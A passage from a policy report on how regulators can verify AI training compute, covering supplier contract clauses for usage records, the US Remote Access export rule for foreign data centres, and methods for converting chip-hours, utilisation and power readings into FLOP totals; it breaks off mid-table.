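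> 6\. Before the Supplier obtains capacity for the Developer from another company, it shall bind that company in writing to terms with the same effect as clauses 1 to 9, including this one. The Supplier shall send the Developer a copy, but may remove the prices. The Supplier is liable for that company's failures.

Even records kept honestly contain mistakes. If 128 chips were out of order for three days but stayed on the log, the record would overstate use by 9,216 chip-hours, or about 0.16%. A developer near the threshold has a reason to look only for errors that raise its total, so the regulator needs to see any corrections. Neither Article 28 of the GDPR nor Article 30 of DORA requires a contract term that provides for this.

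> 7\. The Customer, the Developer and the Regulator may report an error to the Supplier, which shall answer with reasons within ten days. To correct a record, the Supplier shall issue a new signed version, or obtain one from the original signer, and keep the old one.

Withholding payment works better than threatening to terminate the contract. A developer that terminates in the fifth week loses its cluster in the middle of training, and it cannot terminate once the rental is over. Ten per cent of the operator's €11.8 million rent is €1.18 million, well above the €0.4 million a year that disclosure costs the operator in the example. Termination is still useful against unauthorised subcontracting, for which the DORA rules also allow it.

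> 8\. The Customer may hold back 10% of the price until the Developer or its auditor has every record. If a record is 15 days late, the Customer may suspend all payments, and after 30 days it may end the contract. The Customer may end the contract at once if the Supplier breaks clause 5 or 6.

Local law may forbid the operator from disclosing its records. The contract cannot override that law, but it can require the operator to have checked for such restrictions before signing, and it can let the customer end the contract if they apply. The contract should not release the developer from its own duty to the regulator, because that would make operators in countries with strict secrecy laws more attractive to developers.

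> 9\. The Supplier confirms that it has checked the laws that apply to it and knows of none that prevents it from carrying out these clauses. If that changes, it shall tell the Customer and the Developer at once where the law allows, hand over what it lawfully can, and let the Customer end the contract without charge.

### If the reseller's contract omits the onward duty

If the developer's contract contains every term except clause 6, and the reseller signs an ordinary lease with the operator, the reseller has still promised to supply records. But it has no way to make the operator produce them.

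| What the regulator wants | If both contracts contain the terms | If the operator never accepted them |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the chips | The reseller's customer file, which an auditor can match to the operator's logs | The reseller's customer file only |
| How many chip-hours | The operator's signed monthly records | The operator's invoices to the reseller, if they give chip-hours and the reseller is free to show them |
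| Raw logs, serial numbers and power readings | Copies from the operator | Nothing, unless the operator volunteers them |
| A look at the data centre | An inspection within ten days | Nothing, unless the operator agrees |
| Whether the operator leased chips elsewhere | A request for consent before the change | Possibly nothing |

The regulator can also ask the developer for its training logs and compute estimate, but the developer wrote both. The best remaining evidence is the invoices, which may list only "cluster services, €11.8 million". At a guessed price of €1.50 to €3 per chip-hour, that amount would buy between 3.9 million and 7.9 million chip-hours. This range is far too wide to determine whether a model close to the threshold exceeds it.

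The developer could sue the reseller for the missing records, but damages would not produce the logs, and a small reseller might be unable to pay. The omission is much easier to fix while the rental is still running, because the operator wants the rest of its rent and can sign a short agreement directly with the developer. After the rental ends, the regulator would have to turn to the host government or the chip supplier.

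### Can a small customer impose such terms?

These terms are of little use if no supplier will sign them. A start-up that wants to rent 64 chips from one of the largest cloud companies will usually have to accept that company's standard contract or go elsewhere. Even banks, which spend far more, have had this problem. According to DORA's recitals on EUR-Lex, financial firms often struggle to negotiate the terms their regulators expect, and can have difficulty enforcing access and audit rights already in their contracts.

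A public authority can write the terms for everyone. Article 28 of the GDPR lets the European Commission and national authorities adopt standard clauses, and the Commission did so in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021). Standard clauses save a small customer the cost of drafting, and a cloud company can approve them once for all its customers. But the company doesn't have to accept them. DORA only requires the parties to consider using standard clauses developed by public authorities.

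Pooled audits reduce what each customer pays for inspections. The European Commission's 2024 regulation allows several customers of the same provider to organise an audit together or appoint someone to do it for them. If an audit of the operator cost €300,000 (an invented figure), it would add 2.5% to the cost of the developer's €11.8 million rental. Six developers sharing the audit equally would pay €50,000 each, or about 0.4% of a rental that size. A shared auditor could also compare all six developers' records with the number of chips in the building, which no single tenant could do. The operator would also benefit, because it would host one audit team instead of six.

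Providers may offer a certificate or their own audit report as a cheaper substitute. The same regulation accepts these where appropriate, but banks that use them can't rely on them alone over time and must keep the right to carry out their own audits. DORA lets the smallest financial firms agree to delegate their inspection rights to an independent third party that the provider appoints. A compute rule shouldn't copy this concession, because it would let the operator choose who checks its logs.

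The strongest of these tools is a legal ban on signing without the terms. Under DORA, a bank's contract for an important technology service must contain the access rights, and the subcontracting rules allow the bank to sign only if the conditions on subcontractors are met. The bank's negotiators therefore can't drop the terms, and a cloud company that refuses them risks losing the business of every EU financial firm that needs such a service. The same ban would help AI developers less when chips are scarce, and a developer whose provider refused might have to pay more elsewhere or postpone training.

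DORA also supplements contracts with direct supervision of the largest technology suppliers. EU financial regulators can designate a supplier as critical to the financial sector. If the supplier is based outside the EU, financial firms may use it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. A supervisor, the Lead Overseer, can demand information from designated suppliers and impose daily penalties of up to 1% of their average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day and €500 million in total. An AI law could do the same for large foreign compute providers, although a small operator might stop serving EU customers instead.

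Even then, the Lead Overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authority does not object. A supplier can therefore refuse when an inspection matters most. The contractual rights in Article 30 have an advantage here because the supplier consents when it signs, while it still wants the customer's business.

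## What does the US rule of November 2026 require of chip sellers and foreign data centres?

The United States also imposes its requirements while the operator is still trying to buy chips. Its Remote Access Rule requires a company that sells advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre to find out who rents computing power there. The sale needs a licence if companies from China or certain other countries have access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026, while the bureau was still inviting comments.

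The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on US technology, according to BIS's press release (BIS, 2026). BIS did not write the rule to measure AI training, but the rule relies on a chip supplier's power over a foreign operator, as a compute regulator might.

### Why renting out a chip was not an export

In a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing, BIS said that renting out computing capacity is not an export and falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also allowed companies to let people abroad use a program on a US server, as long as the users couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Wiley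 thinks the new rule considerably narrows the exemption for computing capacity but does not abolish it.

The exemption became more important once BIS restricted sales of advanced chips to China. According to National Law Review (2026), Chinese companies could no longer lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Data centres there served Chinese customers, and some of the chips were probably smuggled from there into China.

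The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with limits that depended on the country. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule, and the Remote Access Rule now formally repeals most of it. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which older guidance still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

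### When a sale needs a licence

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. It requires a licence if all of the following are true:

- Someone exports advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, from the US, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
- The chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.
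- The person making the sale or transfer knows this at the time.

A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in the group, including China, Russia and Iran, while National Law Review counts 22. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies owned or controlled by people or firms in those countries. Jones Day's description would therefore cover a Singapore cloud company whose majority owner is a Chinese citizen, although the headquarters test would not.

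BIS reviews licence applications for data centres with Chinese tenants case by case, though none of the usual licence exceptions applies. This puts these data centres in a better position than Chinese buyers. According to Katten, BIS presumes that it will refuse direct sales to restricted companies, apart from sales of the lower-performance chips for China and Macau that it has reviewed case by case since January.

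The new section does not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review points out that a chip installed there has never left the country, so the section does not restrict a Chinese company that rents from a US site. The unfinished 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have covered those rentals.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

BIS bases TPP, its measure of chip speed, on the step that takes up most of an AI chip's time: multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Each such step counts as two operations. The formula is:

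TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × length of the numbers in bits

The speed is the manufacturer's claimed maximum. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which at 16 bits corresponds to 494.75 trillion steps per second (2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832). Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by the length in bits makes the figures for different lengths comparable.

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 H100s stay under the threshold and 758 exceed it, by only 656 TPP. National Law Review calculated the equivalent for other hardware:

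| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The cluster of 4,096 H100s in the running example has an aggregate TPP of about 64.8 million, more than five times the threshold. If the developer had a Chinese parent company, the supplier would need a licence for its next shipment to the operator.

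WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. At their rated 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about 0.53 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment, so a site far below the 10-megawatt mark can now require a licence.

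The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several linked sites. Linked sites share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. Two linked sites that each offer a Chinese company 400 H100s together provide it with 12.7 million TPP. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted companies from the rest.

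The law firms' descriptions differ on whether to add up the capacity of unrelated customers. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that companies within the rule's scope receive, which suggests a single total for all of them. Katten refers to more than 12 million TPP for "a" restricted company and advises operators to keep a total for each customer group. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 500 H100s each would have 7.9 million TPP individually, below 12 million, but 15.8 million together. A cautious operator would use the combined figure.

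### What the seller must ask

A seller cannot avoid the licence requirement by asking no questions. "Knowledge" in the EAR already includes awareness that something is highly probable. Under Note 3 to the new section, as quoted by National Law Review, a seller that wants to show it lacks knowledge must also "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks.

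Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's customers. BIS says in the preamble that it wants to stop companies from using restructurings or spin-offs to escape the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads this as a broad view of who counts as an ultimate parent, because a seller has to consider control as well as ownership.

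If the data centre refuses to answer or is unable to, that is a "red flag" under the Note. The seller is then presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt before it ships. It can look for other evidence, apply for a licence or drop the sale.

Suppose the operator in the running example orders the 16,384 new chips, and the supplier asks about its customers. The operator knows that a reseller rents 4,096 H100s but not who uses them, because the reseller has kept the developer's name secret. The developer is European, so no restricted company is involved, but the operator cannot show this. Its inability to answer counts against the sale just as a refusal would. To get the chips, the operator has to press the reseller for the developer's identity and ownership. The rule therefore puts pressure on the reseller, which is two steps away from the supplier, without requiring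 a flow-down clause. Katten warns that an opaque reseller or broker arrangement can trigger the licence requirement even in an allied country.

The presumption in Note 3 also corrects a weakness of gatekeepers that depend on the companies they check. A seller would otherwise benefit from knowing as little as possible, but under the presumption it needs a licence when it lacks information, just as it would if it had found a problem.

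False answers are a harder problem. Note 3 requires "sufficient" information, but the wording the law firms quote does not require an outside auditor to check it. As with the January export licences, the seller has little reason to question a plausible customer list. The seller only has to be able to produce the list, so BIS does not automatically see it.

### Duties that stay with the chips

A data centre might have no Chinese customers when it buys its chips and take some on a year later. The rule partly addresses this by requiring suppliers to notify recipients of the limits on use. When a supplier ships chips without a licence, it must tell the recipient that using them to give restricted companies more than 12 million TPP will require a licence, and that whoever uses them this way must apply for it. The supplier must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance,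 according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten adds that the notice must be in writing. BIS can then show the notice to an operator that later claims it didn't know about the requirement.

BIS treats a change of use as a transfer within the country, even if no chip moves. If an operator rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company and then adds another 100, the customer's access rises from 11.1 million to 12.7 million TPP, and the operator needs a licence for the increase. The licence requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that bought them second-hand and had no part in importing them. WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centres that US companies run.

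The "de minimis" provisions of the EAR can exempt a foreign product from US controls if only a small share of its content is from the US. A company cannot use this exemption for chips built into a foreign-made server if it knows of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain. BIS can also notify a company in writing that it needs a licence for certain items and destinations, whatever the company's own checks have shown.

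The rule binds the foreign operator as well as the chip seller. But if the operator has no assets in the United States, BIS's best way to enforce the rule against it is probably still to restrict its supply of new chips.

### Customers who train models for restricted companies

A restricted company doesn't need to rent chips if someone else will train a model for it. In the preamble, BIS therefore extends the licence requirement to data centres whose unrestricted customers train AI models for a restricted company, take part in such training, or provide models to such a company. BIS calls these "SI" models, for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

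Read literally, this could include the European developer in the running example. If the developer sold its finished model to a Chinese company, the operator would be giving access to 64.8 million TPP to a company that provides models to China. The chip supplier would need to know about a sale that the developer might make months after training, to a company that neither the operator nor the reseller deals with. It is unclear whether BIS intends to go this far, or whether ordinary paid access to a model over the internet counts as providing it.

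Katten recommends that operators ask customers to state in writing what they will use the chips for, including any model training. A customer that plans to break the rule can easily sign a false statement. An operator can look up a company's ownership in a register, but the eventual buyer of a model may not exist yet when the rental begins.

### Existing customers and recommender systems

Many foreign data centres already served Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. Those that provide a "significant" amount of compute must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to continue doing so. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that all the new requirements take effect in 90 days, but the law firms agree that the rule applied from publication and that the 90 days concern existing services. Shipments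 already on their way on 19 November fall under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

WilmerHale doubts the legal basis for the 90-day licence. An operator that continues an existing rental sends no chips anywhere and does not change their use, so it is unclear which prohibition the licence would lift. BIS also does not define "significant", although it seems to mean the 12 million threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would withhold new chips from the operator instead of fining it for using the chips it already has.

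One exception lets a data centre provide any amount of compute to a restricted company if the chips are used only for a "commercial recommender system", the software that ranks or suggests products and content for a shop's or social network's users. A system that generates text, images, video, software or other new content does not qualify. The supplier must report the customer's name, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks performed to BIS.

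The rule and its preamble appear to conflict on this exception. Katten notes that the preamble lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days but then requires a licence, so it advises clients to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it. The exception would also be hard to police, because the same chips can rank videos one day and train a language model the next, and no one can tell which from the customer's name or the capacity.

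### Names and capacity, but no usage records

The rule creates several kinds of record, and some of them never leave the companies involved.

| Record | Who provides it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre's customer checks, including ownership | The data centre | The chip seller, which must be able to show BIS |
| Notice that a change of use may need a licence | The chip seller | The data centre |
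| Report on a recommender system, including aggregate TPP | The supplier | BIS |
| Monthly report on chips sent to US-owned recipients in five countries | The exporter | BIS |
| Chip-hours used, or total FLOP | Apparently no one has to | – |

The rule appears not to require anyone to hand over measured usage. Katten, Jones Day and National Law Review each go through the obligations, and none mentions such a duty. Even the TPP figure in the recommender report describes only the capacity a customer can access. A rental of 4,096 H100s comes to 64.8 million TPP whether the chips run at full speed for 60 days or stand idle for six. Without the running time and utilisation, the figure cannot show whether a model has passed the EU's threshold.

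To comply, operators will still need internal records of which chips each customer can use and when that changes, so that they know a group of customers stays below 12 million TPP across linked sites. Katten advises operators to keep track of this and to write contracts that ban restricted use and resale and give the operator rights to audit, suspend and terminate. An operator that did this would hold much of the information a compute regulator wants. BIS could then ask for usage figures without requiring much new equipment.

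The monthly delivery reports may be the most useful for checking an operator's logs. They identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the TPP, the quantity and the date. If an operator claimed to run 3,000 chips in a building and the exporter had reported delivering 8,000 there, someone would have to explain the difference. But the reports cover only certain recipients in certain countries, and they do not track the chips after delivery.

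### The older 50 per cent test and Nvidia's terms

BIS also used the preamble to reinterpret a rule from October 2023, now in section 744.23 of the EAR. That rule requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" that is headquartered in China or another restricted country, or whose ultimate parent is. Many companies took this to cover only chips sent to such an entity. BIS now holds that it also covers chips that the entity buys directly or indirectly, and chips in a data centre where the entity is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 per cent of total compute.

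The older test depends on the share of a data centre that the restricted company uses, while the new one depends on an absolute amount. One can apply without the other, as in these invented cases with a single Chinese customer:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | Share | Aggregate TPP | Test that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Older test |
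| 16,384 | 1,000 | 6% | 15.8 million | New test |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 19.0 million | Both |
| 16,384 | 500 | 3% | 7.9 million | Neither |

BIS also claims that the older rule has always had this meaning. If so, a company that supplied a data centre mainly for a Chinese tenant in 2024 broke the law, and BIS advises such companies to submit a "voluntary self-disclosure". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review treats the prohibition as retroactive.

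BIS can argue from the wording that "for" is broader than "to", and that a data centre ordering chips to fill a Chinese company's contract is arguably buying them for that company. In May, BIS (2026) also reminded exporters that they still needed licences for chips "for" such companies, despite the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. But the 2023 rule did not expressly mention remote access, and BIS had twice advised that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR. A seller that relied on that advice could fairly say it had no warning of a 50 per cent test. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before making any disclosure.

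Nvidia seems to have adopted a similar limit shortly before the rule appeared. Tom's Hardware reports that in early November the company told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA reported that the cap applied only to new business, which would let an operator keep a larger share of existing Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware says it is unclear how effective the terms have been.

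Nvidia's cap would keep most operators below the 50 per cent test if their share of business roughly matches their share of compute, but it would do much less to keep them below 12 million TPP. In a data centre with 16,384 H100s, 49 per cent is 8,028 chips, more than ten times the number allowed without a licence. Only a site with fewer than about 1,550 H100s could rent 49 per cent of them to Chinese companies and stay under the new threshold.

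### Licences for five countries

Suppliers now need a licence for any destination in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. BIS decides case by case, considering how well the country controls exports and cooperates with US enforcement. It can also add more countries. Holland & Knight mentions a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates as well, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, but the other firms list only the first five countries.

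Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must then send BIS the monthly delivery reports. If the operator in the running example were a Malaysian company, BIS could attach conditions to every licence for its new chips, as it did in January for sales to China.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be expanding that power, because the rule regulates a service that foreign companies provide as well as the export of chips. BIS itself seems to have had doubts about its power, since it had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to technology through cloud services. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed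 the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, but it has not become law. Someone challenging the rule in court could ask why BIS wanted a new statute if the 2018 act was enough.

That argument is suggestive but not decisive, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it already has. BIS can also reply that section 744.24 requires a licence to move a chip when the seller knows of a certain use, and does not directly forbid anyone to rent out computing power. Export law has long restricted goods according to their use, and the EAR already define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use.

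This reply works well for a US supplier about to ship chips to a data centre with large Chinese customers. It is less convincing for a foreign operator that takes on a Chinese tenant years after delivery, because the only new event is a service contract. For operators that continue an existing rental, even the argument from changed use does not apply. A court could therefore uphold the duties on sellers, including Note 3, and strike down the 90-day requirement.

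BIS states in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### Cost, competition and possible changes

Holland & Knight expects a significant new compliance burden on chip designers, exporters, data centres and cloud companies. Lenders may also have to do more, since a borrower that loses access to chips could struggle to repay. Katten advises lenders to add export-control checks to their loan decisions and to treat certain breaches as a default. Neither firm estimates the cost. Much of the work, such as tracing a customer's owners, takes about as long for a small tenant as for a large one, so small operators will probably pay more per chip.

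The rule's exemptions show its effects on competition. A US-owned data centre in Malaysia can receive chips without the country licence, while a local rival has to apply and wait. Restricted companies can also rent from sites inside the United States without triggering section 744.24, which may draw some business away from Southeast Asia. BIS describes global adoption of American technology as a US goal, but an operator that depends on Chinese customers now has a stronger reason to look for chips from non-US suppliers.

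BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can revise the rule afterwards. Morrison Foerster identifies the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues for companies to raise. Jones Day's analysis of 1 December mentions no amendment or lawsuit. The deadline for existing services comes four weeks after comments close, so operators may have to get licences before they know whether BIS will change the threshold.

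## Which records show how much compute was used, and how is the figure worked out?

BIS counts the capacity a customer can use, while the EU counts the operations that went into a model. To convert one figure into the other, a regulator needs to know how long the chips ran and how close they came to full speed. An operator's ordinary business records are usually good evidence of running time but much weaker evidence of speed.

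### What each record shows

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation log | Which chips an account had, and when | Whether the chips were working |
| Bill | The type of hardware and the hours charged | Whether the customer used those hours |
| Utilisation reading | How busy the chips were | Which calculations the model needed |
| Power reading | How much electricity the chips drew | How many operations they performed |
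| Network reading | Which machines exchanged data | How much computing they did |

The 60-day rental in the running example would probably be a reservation, so the bill would be the same even if the chips stood idle for a week. According to Heim and colleagues, no major provider publishes exactly how it measures and invoices usage, so two operators may define a "chip-hour" differently.

Network readings are a poor measure of how much compute was used, but they help show which logs cover the same job. Machines that constantly exchange data are probably working together, and heavy traffic to another site may mean that chips there took part too.

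Complete logs can be large. *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, and suggests that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. At the same failure rate, 4,096 chips would have about two failures a day, or 120 over the rental. An auditor could handle that many, so the developer's contract can reasonably require the full logs.

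### From chip-hours to FLOP

The calculation multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines, uses the same formula in its "hardware-based approach". If the number of chips changes during the rental, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

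In the running example, an H100 has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Sixty days contain 5,184,000 seconds. At full speed throughout, 4,096 chips would therefore perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the actual total depends on the utilisation:

| Utilisation | Total FLOP | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 × 10^24 | No |
| 34% | 7.1 × 10^24 | No |
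| 40% | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| 50% | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 60% | 1.26 × 10^25 | Yes |

The rental crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold at a utilisation of about 47.6%, and each percentage point of utilisation adds 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. An operator could therefore log the time each chip was used to the second, and the regulator still could not tell whether the model is above the threshold without knowing the utilisation.

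All the rates in the table are plausible. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for training language models. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data to move through memory and because some calculations can't start until others finish. Baker and colleagues report a wider range across all AI work, from below 1% to around 90%, but say training commonly reaches about 50%.

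The peak speed also depends on the number format. Chips typically handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so with 8-bit training the same rental would cross the threshold at a utilisation of only 24%. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers, whereas TPP gives longer numbers more weight. *Training Compute Thresholds* agrees with the Commission, arguing that precision makes only a marginal difference to what a model can do for a given number of operations. A usage record therefore needs to include the number format, which the operator may have to get from the developer.

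A regulator can rule out small rentals without knowing the utilisation or the number format. Even at full speed with 8-bit numbers, an H100 would need about 1.4 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP, so a rental of fewer chip-hours cannot have crossed the threshold on its own. The developer's rental, at 5.9 million chip-hours, is too large to rule out this way.

### Why the operator may not know the utilisation

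The usual measure of utilisation in training compares how many tokens (small pieces of text) the cluster processes per second with the maximum possible for that model on that hardware. To calculate it, the operator would need to know the model's design and how quickly it is processing tokens. The operator normally knows neither, because it can't see the customer's code.

The operator could instead read the chips' performance counters, which record data such as the number of instructions executed. Heim and colleagues found that some providers already collect such data. But reading the counters may require a tool from the chip's manufacturer and privileged access to the machine's software, which an operator that hands over whole machines may not have.

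Utilisation readings are harder to interpret when jobs share a chip. *Training Compute Thresholds* says that current tools cannot measure utilisation separately for each process on a chip, and do not distinguish 16-bit training from 8-bit inference running beside it. Such sharing is probably rare in large training runs. The word "utilisation" causes confusion more often, because a chip can be busy all day and still reach only 40% of its peak speed. The contract therefore has to define utilisation as a share of peak speed, not of time.

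### Defaults, power readings and the developer's own figures

If the operator has no utilisation reading, the regulator can prescribe a default. The Commission has not done so, but it assumes 50% in its examples. For one unnamed language model, it multiplies 370,000 H100-hours by the chip's peak speed and 50% utilisation to get 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 50%, the 10^25 threshold corresponds to about 5.6 million H100-hours, and the developer's rental exceeds that.

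A default utilisation figure needs only the operator's chip-hours, but it can be badly wrong. If the default is high, a developer whose chips ran at 34% utilisation would be treated as over the threshold despite having used only 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Lowering the default to 34% could leave more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP uncounted for a developer that reached 60%. Baker and colleagues face a similar choice when comparing declared work with the chip-hours a data centre has used. They prefer to assume high utilisation, but warn that honest developers may then be unable to account for all their chip-hours.

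Electricity readings come from the operator and don't depend on the customer's honesty. In principle, multiplying the energy used by the number of operations the chips perform per joule gives the total compute. If the 4,096 chips drew their rated 700 watts throughout, they would use about 4.1 gigawatt-hours in 60 days. That energy would yield 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips perform 5.7 × 10^11 operations per joule, and 1.05 × 10^25 if they perform 7.1 × 10^11. To tell these totals apart, the regulator would need to know the chips' efficiency to much better than 25%.

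Estimating compute from power readings is difficult because the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy depends on the work. Baker and colleagues list the number format, the amount of data moved to and from memory, the temperature and the chip's clock speed among the factors that affect it. Raising the clock speed increases the number of operations per second proportionally, but increases power use by more. They think a good model of these effects might give small errors for a known type of work, but the operator often doesn't know the type. Power readings are much better at revealing idle chips, because an idle chip draws considerably less power.

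The developer knows how fast its training ran, and it can also estimate the total without any hardware records. The Commission calls this the architecture-based approach. For many language models, the formula is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each training token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, and then a backward pass calculates how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

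The formula is simple but often close. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds* uses it to estimate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Estimates from the formula and from hardware records differed more, by a factor of about 1.4 across 23 models with both estimates, which is more than enough to move the developer across the threshold.

A regulator can compare the two by dividing the developer's 9 × 10^24 by the 2.1 × 10^25 that the chips could have performed at full speed, which gives an unremarkable utilisation of 43%. If the developer had claimed half as many parameters, utilisation would be 21%, and the regulator would have reason to ask why such an expensive cluster ran so slowly. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends requiring both estimates and taking their harmonic mean, an average that is closer to the smaller number. For estimates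 of 9 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.7 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

Averaging seems a poor choice when one of the two figures comes from a party that wants a low answer. A fairly high default, such as 50%, would be better, and the developer could replace it with its own figure by producing training logs that support that figure. The developer would then lose by withholding information, much as a chip seller does under the US rule.

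### Operations performed and operations required

Even a perfectly accurate reading from the chips may differ from the figure the law requires. When developers use recomputation to save memory, the hardware repeats some operations that would otherwise be necessary only once. Engineers therefore distinguish "hardware FLOP", which include the repeats, from "model FLOP", which don't.

Repeating every prediction step once would raise the count by a third, from six operations per parameter per token to eight. In principle the gap can be larger, and a developer might, for instance, declare 10^25 FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

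The Commission lets developers leave out repeated operations when they compare their compute with the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In the running example, the operator's counters might show a utilisation of 50% and a total of 1.05 × 10^25 hardware FLOP. If the developer repeated every prediction step, a quarter of those operations were repeats, and the model FLOP total is 7.9 × 10^24. The operator's reading would then be above the threshold and the legal figure well below it, even if neither party had made an error or been dishonest.

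The operator cannot distinguish repeated computation from the rest, so the regulator has to take the developer's word for the deduction or examine its code. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) opposes such deductions. It criticises the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers exclude recomputation and discarded branches of development, because this could hide a large part of a project from the regulator. Counting hardware FLOP would suit a scheme that relies on operators' records, but it would give two developers of the same model different totals if one was short of memory and had to recompute more.

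### What counts towards the total

Developers use rented clusters for much more than the final training run. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but it allows extensive exceptions. Casper and colleagues start from the principle that developers should count all the compute they use on a project, and allow fewer exceptions.

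| Computing work | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Include | Include |
| Fine-tuning | Include | Include, unless its only purpose is to reduce risks to society |
| Experiments that produced only lessons for the staff | May leave out | Include |
| Generating private synthetic data | Include | Include |
| Training a larger "teacher" model, whose outputs help train the final one | May leave out | Include |
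| Testing the finished model | May leave out | Include, unless its only purpose is to reduce risks to society |
| Recomputation to save memory | May leave out | Include |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. *Training Compute Thresholds* would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, partly because an auditor would find it hard to tell which model produced a dataset.

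These choices can decide the result as easily as utilisation can. Suppose the developer spends 42 of its 60 days on the main run, four on fine-tuning, eight on generating private data and six on experiments whose results it discards. At 50% utilisation and without recomputation, the cluster performs 1.75 × 10^23 FLOP a day.

| Accounting rule | Days counted | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
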